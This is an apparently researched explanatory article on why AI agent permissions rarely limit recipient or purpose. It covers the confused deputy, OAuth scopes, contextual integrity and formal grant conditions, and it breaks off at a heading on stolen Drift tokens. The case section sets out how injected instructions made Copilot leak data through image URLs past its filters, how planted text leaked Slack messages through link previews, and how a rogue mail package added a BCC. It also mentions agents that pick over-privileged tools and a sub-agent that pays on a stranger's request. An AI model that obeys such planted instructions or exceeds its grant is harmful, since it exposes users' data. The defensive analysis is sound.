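# Binding recipient and purpose to the permissions of AI agents

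## What does an agent's permission leave out?

An AI agent is a language model that acts by calling tools, together with the software that runs those calls. Companies and individuals connect agents to mailboxes, databases and file stores, and give each agent permissions, such as reading certain records or sending mail. These permissions usually cover a type of operation, but seldom who may receive the data or what the recipient may use it for. An action can therefore pass every check and still send data to the wrong person or for the wrong purpose. Researchers working on agent authorization try to prevent this by tying the recipient and purpose to the action that the software carries out.

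Suppose a manager asks an agent to summarize the month's approved overtime records and send the summary to Alice in payroll, so that she can correct people's pay. The agent needs access to the records and a way to send mail, so the manager connects a mail account. The agent's software then receives a credential, the token or key that a service accepts as proof of permission. This credential lets the agent send any message to any address, although the manager intended it to write only to Alice. If something leads the agent to also send the summary to Bob, who runs another department and shouldn't see the figures, the mail service will deliver both copies.

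### From the request to the sent message

A tool call is a structured request from the model that names an operation and its arguments, which software outside the model executes. Model Context Protocol is a standard for connecting models to tools, and its specification page *Tools* (2026) describes how calls are handled. A server publishes a list of tools, each with a name, a description and an input schema. The model picks a tool and fills in the arguments. A client, the program between the model and the server, sends the name and arguments to the server, which performs the operation and returns a result.

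In the example, the model first calls a tool that returns the overtime records. It writes the summary, then proposes a call to a mail tool with Alice's address, a subject line and the text as arguments. Suppose the server behind that tool uses Gmail. Google's *Create and send email messages* explains that the software must build an ordinary email with the address in its "To" line, encode the whole email as a string of characters, and post that string to Gmail with an access token. Gmail checks the token and delivers the message.

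| Stage | Where the recipient appears | Where the purpose appears |
|---|---|---|
| The manager's request | "Alice", by name | In the wording, if the manager gives a reason |
| The model's proposed call | An address among the arguments | In the conversation, outside the call |
| The client's message to the server | The same address | Nowhere, unless the tool's designer added a field for it |
| The server's request to Gmail | The "To" line, inside the encoded email | Nowhere |
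| Gmail's check of the token | No part in the check | Nowhere |

When the model turns the request into a call, it leaves out the purpose, "so that she can correct people's pay", and later components therefore can't check the call against it. The recipient's address is passed all the way through, because the email can't be delivered without it, but only as content. Gmail uses OAuth, a standard that lets users authorize software to act on their accounts without sharing their passwords. An OAuth token carries scopes, which are labels that each name a class of permitted operations. Google describes the gmail.send scope as "Send email on your behalf." A call that adds Bob's address has the same form, token and scope as the call the manager wanted.

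### Who is asking, and what they may do

A principal is any person, organisation, agent or service whose authority counts in a decision. The manager is a principal, and so is the employer, whose rules limit what the manager can delegate. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), a survey of the field, uses "grant" for the part of a user's authority that the user delegates to an agent under stated conditions. The manager's grant is roughly to read the approved overtime records, summarize them, and send the summary to Alice for the pay correction. An approval is an explicit confirmation, by a person or a designated reviewer, that permits a particular sensitive action or widens the grant. If the agent shows the manager a draft addressed to Bob and the manager confirms it, that is an approval.

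The grant in the example exists only as a sentence in a chat, while the software enforces the credential. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) points out that an instruction such as "summarize and send the report" expresses a goal but sets no explicit bounds on operations, recipients or time, so a machine cannot check an action against it. The model fills in the missing details, and the software allows any resulting action that the much wider credential permits.

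People often confuse authentication with authorization. Authentication establishes who is making a request, while authorization determines whether policy allows the requested action. A request can pass authentication and still deserve refusal, as when a known employee asks for a file that only the directors may see. Gmail's token check does some of both, since it ties the request to the manager's account and would reject a token that covered only reading. However, it authorizes sending mail in general.

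An application gateway ordinarily checks whether a token has permission to call a given service. *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (2026) treats this check as necessary but adds a second one for agents, which is whether the user's current request justifies the particular call. Surapani and colleagues likewise treat the model's choice of a tool as a proposal that the surrounding system must still accept or reject. Users seem to think similarly. In the interviews and survey behind *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners cared whether an action matched what they had wanted, as well as whether the rules allowed it.

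Permission to read a document also need not include permission to disclose it. Zhou and Zhang write that a valid permission at one boundary does not establish permission at the next. Google offers separate scopes for viewing mail and for sending it, but neither limits what passes between the two operations, so an agent that holds both can copy anything it reads into a message to anyone. Surapani and colleagues define data exfiltration as this combination of permitted read access and a tool that transmits.

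An export is any action that moves data to a recipient outside the place where the agent read it. The recipient is the person or system that obtains the data when the action takes effect. A sink is any channel through which data can reach a recipient, such as an email, a web request or a shared file. A recipient need not be an addressee. Zhou and Zhang describe an assistant that prepares a report from approved records and can process them either locally or on a hosted service, which receives the records if the assistant chooses it. Similarly, an agent that sent the overtime records to an online summarizer before emailing Alice would already have exported them, and a rule that checked only "To" lines would miss that export.

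### When a flow of data is proper

Whether Alice or Bob *ought* to receive the summary is a question about norms. The best-known account of such norms is contextual integrity, a theory by Helen Nissenbaum of Cornell Tech. In *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, Nissenbaum (2019) defines privacy as the appropriate flow of personal information. A flow is appropriate when it conforms to the norms of its social context, such as health care, education or the workplace. On this view, privacy does not require secrecy. A tenant who shows a landlord proof of income gives up no privacy, because people expect that flow in that setting, but a friend who passes on the details of someone's troubled marriage does violate privacy.

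A fully stated norm has five parameters. In the example they take these values:

- The data subject is the person whom the information is about: each employee who worked overtime.
- The sender is the manager, acting through the agent.
- The recipient is Alice, in her capacity as payroll officer.
- The information type is hours of overtime.
- The transmission principle is the condition under which the information flows: in confidence, and only for correcting pay.

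Nissenbaum holds that all five parameters of an information flow (subject, sender, recipient, information type and transmission principle) must be specified before anyone can tell whether a practice respects privacy. Changing only the recipient, from Alice to Bob, makes the flow improper even if the other four stay the same. The theory describes recipients by role, so if Bob were standing in for Alice in payroll that week, the same message to the same address would be proper. A fixed list of allowed addresses can therefore only approximate the norm.

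The purpose can also change while the recipient stays the same. Suppose Alice gets the same summary at the same address, but this time to decide whom to dismiss. A declared purpose, the reason someone states for using or sending data, is not one of the five parameters, but the theory does address purpose. Nissenbaum argues that a social context is defined by its purposes and values, and concedes that her earlier work gave them too little emphasis. Nissenbaum and Shvartzshnaider write in *Privacy in Context / Interactive Glossary* that norms specify, among other things, the purposes for which information may flow. The transmission principle can therefore include a limit on purpose, as it does in the list above, and using the overtime figures to choose whom to dismiss breaches that limit.

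Anyone enforcing such norms can detect a wrong recipient from the message itself, but a message sent for the wrong purpose may be identical to one sent for the right purpose. Checking purpose therefore requires evidence from outside the message, such as a record of the task. Formal models of purpose are attempts to specify that evidence.

The theory also leaves it to people to set the norms. Some flows have no norm. Nissenbaum and Shvartzshnaider call this a lacuna and ask for a fresh evaluation of the practice. Sending overtime records to the online summarizer could well be such a flow, if nobody at the company ever considered whether it is allowed.

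Software cannot simply infer from a document who should receive it, either. In *Privacy Conductor*, Thornton, Pritom and colleagues (2026) had language models label 105 synthetic documents, mostly from a medical clinic's work, and compared the labels with their own. The models assigned the right level of sensitivity to between 78 and 86 percent of the documents, depending on the model and its settings. They were much worse at reproducing the list of roles that may receive a document, and in the worst case did so for only 23 percent. The researchers had written the reference lists by hand, and another clinic might reasonably write different ones, because two organisations can hold the same document but be obliged to share it with different people.

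### The same failure without an attacker

Bob's address can get into the call through prompt injection, in which the model treats text in material the agent reads as an instruction. For example, an attacker might plant a line in one of the overtime records instructing any assistant that processes the file to copy Bob. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes such attacks as combining a source, through which the attacker influences the system, with a sink, such as the ability to send information to a third party. The agent is then what security researchers call a confused deputy, a program with legitimate authority steered by someone who lacks that authority.

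The same message can also go out when nobody intends harm. The agent may reply to all because Alice's last email copied Bob. It may find an old note saying that Bob likes to see the overtime figures, and copy him in to be helpful. The company directory may list two people called Alice, and the agent may choose the wrong one. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) describes a similar problem with an agent that a user has told to book a table. The agent gives the user's address to one restaurant, but the booking fails. It then tries another restaurant, and the first still has the address.

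Specialists do plan for accidental disclosure. The Model Context Protocol specification recommends that clients show a tool's inputs to the user before the call, to avoid "malicious or accidental data exfiltration". Thornton and colleagues assume that all parties act in good faith and study only inadvertent disclosure.

A defence that only searches incoming text for hostile instructions will miss accidents, which involve no hostile text, even if they end in the same outgoing message as an attack. A check on the outgoing action can catch Bob's address however it got there. This check is performed by a reference monitor, a component outside the model that examines every protected action before it takes effect. Checking beforehand matters because disclosure is hard to reverse. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* notes that by the time a user withdraws consent, later recipients may already have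 stored the data.

A reference monitor also needs something definite to compare the action with. For a disclosure of data, *From Intent to Execution Grant* (2026) proposes that the grant specify the exact data fields, the recipient, the channel, the purpose and the operation. The scope gmail.send specifies only the channel and the operation, so the agent chooses the data, the recipient and the purpose.

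## Why do ordinary access controls not check recipient or purpose?

Access controls rarely check who prompted an operation or why. Engineers ran into the resulting problem long before language models, in a case involving a compiler.

### Hardy's compiler

Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes a loss of data about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare kept a Fortran compiler in a directory called SYSX. Users who ran the compiler could name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also recorded which language features people used, in a file called STAT in the same directory. So that it could write to STAT, the engineers gave the compiler a "home files license", which let it write to any file in SYSX.

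SYSX also contained BILL, the company's billing file. One user learned the file's name and gave that name to the compiler as the destination for debugging output. The user had no right to write to BILL, but the operating system checked only the compiler's license, which covered the whole directory, so the compiler overwrote the billing records.

Hardy considers several repairs inside the compiler and finds a flaw in each. If the compiler refused file names in other directories, users couldn't send output where they legitimately wanted it. If it refused names in SYSX, it would block people who had access to that directory. If it refused only BILL, it wouldn't protect the directory's other sensitive files, and programmers would have to update the compiler whenever someone added another. A rule that stops an agent from mailing Bob has the same weakness, because many other people at the company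 shouldn't see the overtime figures either.

The compiler's authority came from two sources, the user who ran it and the license. Hardy calls it a confused deputy because it could not specify which authority to use for each file. Tymshare added a system call that let a program choose between them, so a request to open BILL on the user's authority would fail. But some programs soon needed more than two authorities, and some authorities had nothing to do with files.

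### Agents and ambient authority

*Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) defines the confused deputy by four conditions. A user lacks a certain privilege, a deputy holds it, the user sends the deputy a request, and the deputy exercises the privilege as a consequence. An agent can meet these conditions in at least two ways:

- The agent uses the manager's credential. An outsider who plants an instruction in an overtime record has no right to send mail from the manager's account. The agent does have that right, and it sends the summary to Bob.
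- The agent uses a service account, which belongs to a piece of software instead of a person, and this account can read every department's records. Bob asks the agent for the overtime summary. He has no right to read the records, but the account has, so the agent gives him the figures.

*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) has an example much like Bob's question, in which an employee without access to the personnel database asks an agent for everyone's salary. According to the paper, the agent should have acted with the employee's permissions instead of its own. That rule would keep the records from Bob when he asks for them, but it wouldn't stop the planted instruction, because the manager's permissions allow sending mail to anyone.

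The four conditions don't cover accidents. If the agent copies Bob because of an old note that the manager wrote, nobody who lacked the privilege has made a request. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) describes the compiler's fault more broadly, arguing that the compiler had proper access but used it "for the wrong purpose". This description fits both the old note and the planted instruction.

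Miller and colleagues attribute such faults partly to ambient authority, which they define as authority "that is exercised, but not selected, by its user". For example, when a Unix program tries to open a file, it supplies the file's name but no credential, and the system grants or refuses the request based on the account the program runs under.

Tool calls work in much the same way. The model supplies an address and a text, and the mail tool's server adds a stored token. The model doesn't choose the token and usually has no information about what it permits. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026), in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, note that an agent's authority is fixed when someone issues it and is invisible to the planner, the component that chooses the agent's actions. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (2026) cites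 research which found that Model Context Protocol servers commonly reuse a cached authorization regardless of who the caller is.

Ambient authority makes it hard to limit a permission to its intended purpose. As Miller and colleagues explain, a program that can't identify the authority it is using can't associate that authority with the purpose for which it received it. If the compiler had held one key for billing and accepted another from the user for debugging output, it could have kept the two apart. It would still have needed to use the right key for each task, since a program that tries every key until one works can open the wrong file. An agent that uses a single mail token for every task has no separate key for correcting people's pay.

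The compiler also got the file name and the permission to write from different places. Miller and colleagues warn that deputies are likely to become confused when a resource's name and the authority over it travel separately through a system. Bob's address may likewise come from a document, while the permission to send mail comes from the manager. Hardy proposed fixing this with capabilities, which keep the name and the permission together.

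### What a role or a scope covers

Role-based access control assigns permissions to roles, such as "payroll assistant", and gives each person or program one or more roles. When a caller requests an operation, the system checks whether one of the caller's roles permits it. Surapani and colleagues find roles too coarse for controlling individual tool calls. For instance, a support assistant agent's permissions should depend on the customer, the state of the ticket and the sensitivity of the data.

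Attribute-based access control is more flexible because it bases decisions on attributes of the caller, the resource, the action and the circumstances, which can include a recipient and a purpose. But a trustworthy source has to supply those attributes. Software can read the recipient from the arguments of a call, while the purpose may be available only from the model. Surapani and colleagues point out that the decision then depends on information from the component that the rule is supposed to control.

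The cloud permission systems of Amazon, Google and Microsoft have similar limits, and none of them ties a call to the user's task. According to Surapani and colleagues, Amazon's system can restrict an agent to certain categories of tools, Google's can bind a credential to each tool, and Microsoft's can assign roles to the agent's identity.

OAuth scopes are simpler still. A correction to the OAuth 2.0 standard in RFC Editor's *RFC Errata* (2021) describes the scope parameter as "a space-delimited list of case-sensitive strings". *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) includes a short program that checks such a list. The program takes a token and the name of the required scope, decodes the token with the issuer's public key, and allows the call if the name is in the token's scope list. It doesn't receive the call's arguments, so it can't check the recipient. One of the book's sample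 scopes, data:export, lets an agent export data to external systems without limiting which ones.

For a typical mail token, a service might check the following fields:

| Field | Question the check answers | Message to Alice | Message to Bob |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account | Whose mailbox does the token open? | The manager's | The manager's |
| Lifetime | Is the token still valid? | Yes | Yes |
| Audience | Is the token meant for this service? | Yes | Yes |
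| Scope | Does the token permit sending mail? | Yes | Yes |
| Recipient | No such field | – | – |
| Purpose | No such field | – | – |

A token's "audience" is the service that accepts the token, not the person who receives a message. *Resource Indicators for OAuth 2.0* (Campbell, Bradley and Tschofenig, 2020) specifies how a client tells the authorization server, which issues tokens, which protected resource it wants to use. The server can then restrict the token to that audience (*Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents*, 2026), so a thief who steals a token for the mail service can't use it at the file store. But in the overtime example, the audience is the mail service whether the message goes to Alice or to Bob.

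Sometimes the audience is also the recipient. If the agent uploads the records to an online summarizer using a token for that summarizer, the summarizer both accepts the token and receives the data. The audience restriction then limits the immediate recipient, but not what the summarizer does with the records afterwards.

Sharma, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond OAuth* that offering finer scopes wouldn't be enough. They distinguish an operator, such as "transfer money", from an operation, which also includes the operands: the amount and the payee. OAuth scopes cover only operators. A service that defined a scope for every combination of payee and amount would have too many scopes to be usable, and it would have to divide amounts into arbitrary ranges. Some operands also don't exist yet when the user gives permission. If a user asks an agent to transfer a quarter of the balance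 at one bank to another, nobody can write the amount into a scope beforehand.

Sharma and colleagues also simulated calls that kept the operator but changed the amount or the payee. Every call passed a check on the operator alone. This follows from how scopes work, so it confirms the problem but does not measure how often agents make such calls. The argument about combinations is strongest for values that the agent computes during a task. It is weaker for the manager's request, where the recipient is one known person whom a more detailed authorization request could name.

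General company rules don't limit an agent to what the user asked for either. Sharma and colleagues give the example of a policy that caps an agent's spending at $500 per transaction. If the user tells the agent to pay $100, the cap still permits a payment of $499. Similarly, an employer might forbid agents to send mail outside the company without approval, but the message to Bob complies because he works there.

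### Why grants exceed the task

Security engineers have long recommended least privilege, which means giving a program only the privileges it needs for its job. This is hard to apply to agents because people delegate authority to an agent before anyone knows what it will do. Zhou and Zhang observe that an agent may discover a resource or change tools only after it has examined intermediate results. The initial grant must allow for these possibilities, so it tends to cover many plans that the agent will never carry out.

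Parkinson and colleagues illustrate this with a coding assistant connected to GitHub, a service that stores programmers' code in repositories. A common type of token lets the assistant use about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, in every repository the user can reach. To summarize the open issues in one repository, it needs two read-only tools. The user could issue a token for just that task, but the next task might be to repair a failing build, which requires writing code, and the one after might concern another repository. A broad token saves the user from issuing a new one each time.

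Uncertainty about the plan can't be the whole explanation, though. Parkinson and colleagues cite a count in which 99.8 percent of 447,000 GitHub workflows had excessive privileges. A workflow is an automated procedure whose steps programmers write in advance, so the permissions it needs are far easier to predict than an agent's. Convenience is another reason. Raghu Nandakumara of the security vendor Illumio, quoted in Help Net Security's *AI agent permissions are outrunning security*, says that organisations put off restricting a new agent until they understand it better, and then rarely restrict it. Permissions can also accumulate. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to Model Context Protocol systems, describes servers whose developers request more scopes as they add features but don't remove those scopes when they retire the features.

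Even a careful administrator may find no single smallest grant for a task. In *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, Xu (2026) examined Google's and Microsoft's tables of the operations that each permission, or scope, allows. Xu counts one grant as smaller than another if its operations are a subset of the other's, so two grants can both be enough for a task while neither contains the other. For example, an agent could read project metadata in BigQuery, Google's data warehouse, with either of two scopes. One allows 286 methods across 10 services, including some that write data. The other is read-only but allows 565 methods across 27 services.

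Xu found no unique smallest grant for about 30 to 33 percent of tasks on Microsoft Graph, the interface to Microsoft's cloud services, and for 3.2 percent of tasks built from Google's resources. Xu generated these tasks from the tables, so real agents may face such choices more or less often. The choice of grant makes little difference to recipients, because the operations are of the kind "send a message", and even the smallest grant that permits sending permits sending to Bob.

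The size of the grant also depends on the plan. Zhou and Zhang express this as a condition on the plan that the agent selects:

π ∈ Π_q(g) such that A(π) ⊆ G

Here g is the goal, and Π_q(g) is the set of plans that achieve it to the required quality, q. A(π) is the set of permissions that plan π needs, and G is the set that the current grant provides. The agent should look for a plan in Π_q(g) that needs only permissions in G.

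Suppose the agent can prepare the overtime summary either by reading the approved records and summarizing them locally, or by retrieving a wider set of records and uploading them to the online summarizer. If both summaries would be good enough, the manager only needs to allow the local plan. But if the manager must give permission before the agent chooses, and wants either plan to succeed, G has to include access to the wider records and the right to upload them.

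Zhou and Zhang stress that trimming permissions after the agent has picked a plan doesn't solve this. The upload plan may need every permission it includes, so a tool that calculates the minimum for that plan will report no excess. The excess shows only when the upload plan is compared with the local one. If no adequate plan fits the grant, the agent can propose a specific extension to it, offer a more modest result or ask for clarification. Some plans are also hard to rank, as when one requires access to sensitive files and another discloses data to an outside service.

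Agents don't reliably choose the less intrusive option by themselves. Parkinson and colleagues cite a test with 544 scenarios in which 6 of 11 agents chose a tool with more privilege than necessary in over 30 percent of cases. They propose showing the planner a penalty for each privilege to help it compare alternatives, but they haven't yet tested how well this works.

Zhou and Zhang's condition can only be as precise as the permissions in G. A plan that sends mail to both Alice and Bob fails if G contains "send mail to Alice", but passes if G contains only "send mail".

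### Whose authority counts?

Several parties can influence a single tool call. Surapani and colleagues arrange them in a chain: the user, the operator who deploys the agent, the orchestrating agent that plans the work, any sub-agents that carry out parts of it, and the service that performs the operation. In the example, these could be the manager, the employer, the agent the manager talks to, a second agent that handles mail, and the mail service.

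An agent's rights may differ from those of the manager who uses it. The employer may forbid the agent to do something that the manager could do by hand, or may give it tools that the manager has no right to use. One agent may also serve several employees, a case that Michael Scott, the security chief of Immuta, a data-access software vendor, raises in Help Net Security's *Immuta CISO predicts critical AI incidents at major enterprises within 18 months*. The employees may all have different permissions, and the agent may create another agent to do part of the job. If the log shows only that a service account read sensitive data, investigators can't tell who authorized the access or why.

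A request can also gain authority as one agent passes it to another. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes an agent that lacks a permission and sends its request to an agent that has it. The second agent may well comply, because developers generally don't train models to question whether the author of a prompt has the authority to give the instruction. Surapani and colleagues trace a case of this kind in which a user allows an agent to summarize the invoices in a mailbox. One message contains a request for payment, and the agent passes the request to a finance sub-agent without mentioning that the user permitted only reading. The sub-agent has a valid credential and makes the payment. The payment service can establish which program called it, but not that a stranger's email prompted the call.

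Ordinary access controls do not check recipient or purpose partly because they lack the necessary information. *AIP* (2026), a proposal for an agent identity protocol, notes that OAuth authenticates the last step in a chain of delegations but does not record the earlier ones. An OAuth extension called token exchange can represent one party acting on behalf of another, but Surapani and colleagues consider its support for long chains only partial. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) proposes requiring cryptographic evidence that links the authority at every step to permission granted by a human.

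Such evidence would help the payment service, and if it included the user's limits, it would have shown that the finance sub-agent lacked authority. But a complete chain doesn't by itself make an action proper. The message to Bob could be improper even if it carried valid proof that the manager delegated sending mail to the agent and that the agent delegated it to its sub-agent.

One answer to the question of whose right counts is to require everyone's. Zhou and Zhang's definition of a grant implies this, since an action must be acceptable to both the user and the organisation and lie within the terms of the delegation. This protects the overtime records when Bob asks for them through a service account, because Bob's own rights don't cover them. It helps little when each party's rights are broad labels. Suppose the manager may send mail, the employer allows agents to send mail, and the manager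 has connected the mail account. Together, these permissions still allow the agent to send mail without restricting the recipient or purpose.

### How a correct policy loses its limits

Suppose the system does record exactly what the manager wants: the agent may send summary S to Alice. Zhou and Zhang use this case to show that the limit can still be lost. When the system requests a credential, it reduces the policy to a general permission to send mail. The mail service correctly validates the credential and delivers whatever the agent submits. Each component has followed its own rules, but the mail service has no information about Alice or S, and checking the credential's authenticity more carefully wouldn't supply that information.

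Zhou and Zhang state what the system would have to preserve:

α(ℰ(M(P))) ⊆ ⟦P⟧

The symbols have these meanings:

- P is the approved policy, "send S to Alice".
- M(P) is the set of credentials and enforcement rules with which the system implements P. Here it is a token for sending mail.
- ℰ(M(P)) is everything those controls allow to happen. Here it is the delivery of any message to any address.
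- α translates these effects into the terms of the policy. For example, it turns an encoded email into "S, sent to Bob".
- ⟦P⟧ is the set of effects that the policy permits.

In words, everything that the controls allow, once translated into the policy's terms, must be something that the policy permits. For the overtime summary, the two sides are:

⟦P⟧ = {(send, S, Alice)}

α(ℰ(M(P))) = {(send, x, r) : x is any content, r is any recipient}

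The condition fails because the lower set contains (send, S, Bob) and the upper set does not. The lower set also includes sending Alice every other document that the agent could send her. The condition concerns what the controls allow, so it fails whenever the system relies on this token alone, even if the agent never writes to Bob.

Controls may be stricter than the policy. A system that blocked all mail would satisfy the condition, but Alice would never get her summary. Zhou and Zhang accept that strict controls can prevent useful work like this, but they require fresh authorization for anything beyond the policy.

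The check can miss a recipient if the translation α leaves one out. Suppose the agent sends a summary to a payroll address that Alice and Bob share, but the system records only Alice as the recipient. The condition then appears to hold even though Bob also gets the summary. Zhou and Zhang therefore require α to include every possible recipient and resource. A computer can then check the condition if the policy and the descriptions of what tools do are simple enough and no action bypasses the controls. Those descriptions can also go out of date. For example, a developer might make a tool forward its input to another company, adding a recipient, without changing the tool's name or arguments.

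A limit on purpose is harder to enforce than a limit on recipient. If P permits sending S to Alice only so that she can correct people's pay, α would have to recover the purpose of each message, which the message alone doesn't reveal. Without other evidence, a cautious translation has to include improper purposes among the possibilities, so the condition fails even when the recipient is right.

Zhou and Zhang conclude that the missing limits must be enforced either by the service's own checks or before the request reaches the service. Surapani and colleagues describe the trade-off. A check close to the model has more information about the task, but the agent may be able to reach the service by another route. A check at the service is much harder to avoid, but by then the request often identifies only the credential holder.

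## How has data left through permitted agent actions?

In 2025 and 2026, researchers and affected companies described at least five cases in which an AI product, or software connected to one, had a valid permission that outsiders could use to obtain data. In two cases, EchoLeak and a flaw in a Slack tool server, researchers demonstrated the leak and no theft is known. In the other three, attackers targeted real users through a fake mail tool called postmark-mcp, tokens stolen from the maker of the Drift chat agent, and Meta's support assistant for Instagram.

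The cases involve three kinds of failure. Software may add a recipient to a permitted message or send it to the wrong recipient. Data may leave through an action that nobody regarded as sending, such as loading an image. Someone other than the intended holder may use a credential without needing the agent.

All five cases involve an attacker or a researcher acting as one. Accidents may be just as common but go unreported, since a company has little reason to publicize a misaddressed message.

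### Hidden channels in Copilot and Slack

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their mail and files. It could read whatever the employee could read, but it couldn't send email, as *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) points out. An administrator who reviewed its tools might reasonably have concluded that it couldn't export anything.

Researchers at the security company Aim Labs found a way for an outsider to extract confidential data through Copilot. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, calls the technique an "LLM Scope Violation". The outsider sends an employee an email that contains instructions for the model. When the employee later asks a question, Copilot retrieves the email along with internal material and follows the instructions, putting confidential details into the web address of an image in its answer. The program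 that displays the answer requests the image automatically, which sends the details to the outsider's server without the employee clicking on anything.

Microsoft had three defences against such attacks, according to Reddy and Gujral. A classifier screened incoming text for injected instructions, a filter removed external links from Copilot's answers, and a content security policy let the display program load images only from approved domains. The researchers got past the classifier with text that resembled ordinary business mail and found a form of link that the filter missed.

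The content security policy came closest to checking recipients, because it listed permitted destinations. However, the list included a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch outside addresses on request. The display program contacted this service, which passed the request on to the outsider's server. The policy checked only the first recipient, and no other control checked whether the final recipient should receive the confidential details.

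Aim Labs reported the flaw in January 2025. Microsoft finished fixing it on its own servers in May, and the details became public in June. Reddy and Gujral write that Copilot now strips embedded images and the overlooked form of link from incoming external mail. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reports Microsoft's statement that nobody had exploited the flaw outside research. That statement is the main evidence that no attack took place, because an employee would have seen at most a broken image and had nothing to report.

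Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of prompt injection causing concrete data exfiltration in a production AI system. Their claim is based on the demonstration, since there is no known victim. Willison (2025) regards EchoLeak as an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products. Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) records a later Copilot flaw of the same general type, disclosed in June 2026, that let an unauthorized attacker obtain information over a network.

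The Slack case also depended on software that fetches web addresses automatically. When someone posts a link in Slack, a workplace messaging service, Slack requests the linked page to show a preview. Anthropic had published a Model Context Protocol server that let an agent read and post Slack messages. A company could configure the server to let the agent post only to one private channel.

Embrace The Red's *Security Advisory* showed that data could leave despite this restriction. In one test, a user asked an agent to summarize a document for the team. Instructions planted in the document led the agent to read a message from a different channel and post a link containing that message to the private channel. Slack requested the link to make a preview, which sent the message to an outside server. In another test, a coding assistant leaked a secret key from a developer's configuration file in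 the same way.

Suppose the manager's agent may post only to a private channel that contains the manager and Alice, and it posts the overtime summary there with a link that includes the figures. Everyone in the channel is entitled to see the figures, but Slack also sends them to whoever runs the linked site. This happens because the restriction covers only the channel, and nothing checks where the links in a message lead.

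By default, most AI systems ask the user to confirm a tool call, and an alert user might notice an odd link. But Embrace The Red expects many users to turn confirmation off over time, and posting to a single private channel seems safe to leave unsupervised.

The fix adds two settings that turn off previews for links and media. With these in place, the test no longer leaked data. Embrace The Red also suggests a list of permitted domains as a more flexible option, but EchoLeak shows that such a list fails if any service on it forwards requests elsewhere.

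Anthropic received the report on 27 May 2025 and archived the server two days later, with no plan to patch it. Programmers were still downloading the server more than 14,000 times a week. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-34072* (2025), an entry added to a public catalogue of vulnerabilities on 2 July, rates the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10, whereas the researcher had rated it 7.5. Both scores describe how serious an attack could be. The only leaks Embrace The Red reports occurred in its own tests.

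### The wrong recipient: postmark-mcp and Meta

Postmark is a service that companies use to send email from their software. A package called postmark-mcp, available on the public code library npm, let AI assistants send email through Postmark. In September 2025, the security company Koi reported that the package was secretly copying every message to an outside address.

Its author had copied legitimate code from Postmark's public repository and published it on npm under the same name. The first 15 versions worked as users expected. Version 1.0.16 added one line that put the outside address in the BCC field. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* dates that version to 17 September 2025. Postmark confirmed that the package was an impostor and denied any part in it.

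Anyone who installed the package let it send mail on their behalf to any address. The model proposed a call with the right recipient, and the package then added another. For example, a manager could approve a message to Alice and the agent could propose exactly that message, but the tool would also send it to Bob. The model had no information about the extra address, and nothing compared the recipients in the call with those in the email that was sent.

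Both companies treat this as actual theft. Postmark describes the package as "stealing user emails", but neither names a victim or says how many messages were stolen. Koi estimates that 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day went to the outside address. It starts from 1,500 downloads a week and assumes that a fifth are in use, each by a separate organisation that sends 10 to 50 emails a day.

Koi admits that these numbers are guesses, and they may well be too high. ThaiCERT counts just over 1,643 downloads before the package disappeared from npm, and one organisation can download a package many times. Koi sells a product that detects such packages, so it has an interest in the threat looking large.

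The author deleted the package from npm without explanation after Koi contacted him. Existing installations kept working and copying mail. Users had to remove the package themselves, search their mail logs, and replace any passwords or keys they had sent by email.

In the Meta case, a password reset link reached the wrong person. Meta (2026) introduced its AI support assistant in March to resolve account problems "from start to finish". The assistant could reset passwords, according to The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta’s AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts*.

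Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, describes a bug in High Touch Support, an AI-assisted system that people locked out of Instagram could ask to email them a reset link. The system should have rejected any address that didn't match the one on the account, but it failed to verify the match, so an attacker could request a link for someone else's account and receive it at their own address. The attacker could then choose a new password and log in, unless the owner had turned on two-factor authentication.

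Meta had permitted the system to send reset links, whose purpose was to let owners back into their accounts. Checking the recipient against the address on file would also have protected that purpose fairly well, because that address was Meta's evidence of who the owner was.

Meta maintains that the AI tool "functioned as intended" and blames a separate part of the code. Press reports focus on the chatbot. Krebs on Security (2026) reported that it would readily add an email address to an existing account, and Help Net Security's *Hackers used Meta’s AI support system to hijack over 20,000 Instagram accounts* (2026) describes videos in which attackers ask it to do so. Both versions can be true, since the chatbot may have passed on the request as designed while the code that should have refused it did not. A model can't reliably tell from a conversation who owns an account, so ordinary software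 had to check ownership.

The Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) lists 20,225 people affected and dates the breach to 17 April, more than six weeks before Meta discovered it on 31 May. The total is probably an upper bound. Meta describes its count of 37 users in Nebraska that way in its letter to the state, because some of the people who logged in may have been the accounts' real owners.

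Attackers took control of some accounts, and Krebs on Security reported that they posted pro-Iranian images and messages on those of the Obama White House and the Chief Master Sergeant of the US Space Force. They could also have copied direct messages, dates of birth and contact details, but Meta writes that it doesn't know what they accessed, if anything.

Meta's spokesperson announced on 1 June that the company had fixed the problem. The next day more users reported losing their accounts, and members of the Telegram channels that had spread the method claimed that it still worked, according to The Next Web. Meta writes that it disabled the tool and cancelled outstanding reset links on 31 May, but its letter of 5 June lists the address check as still to be repaired before the tool returns. The fix announced on 1 June was therefore the removal of the tool. The later complaints might concern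 accounts that attackers had already taken.

### The stolen Drift tokens

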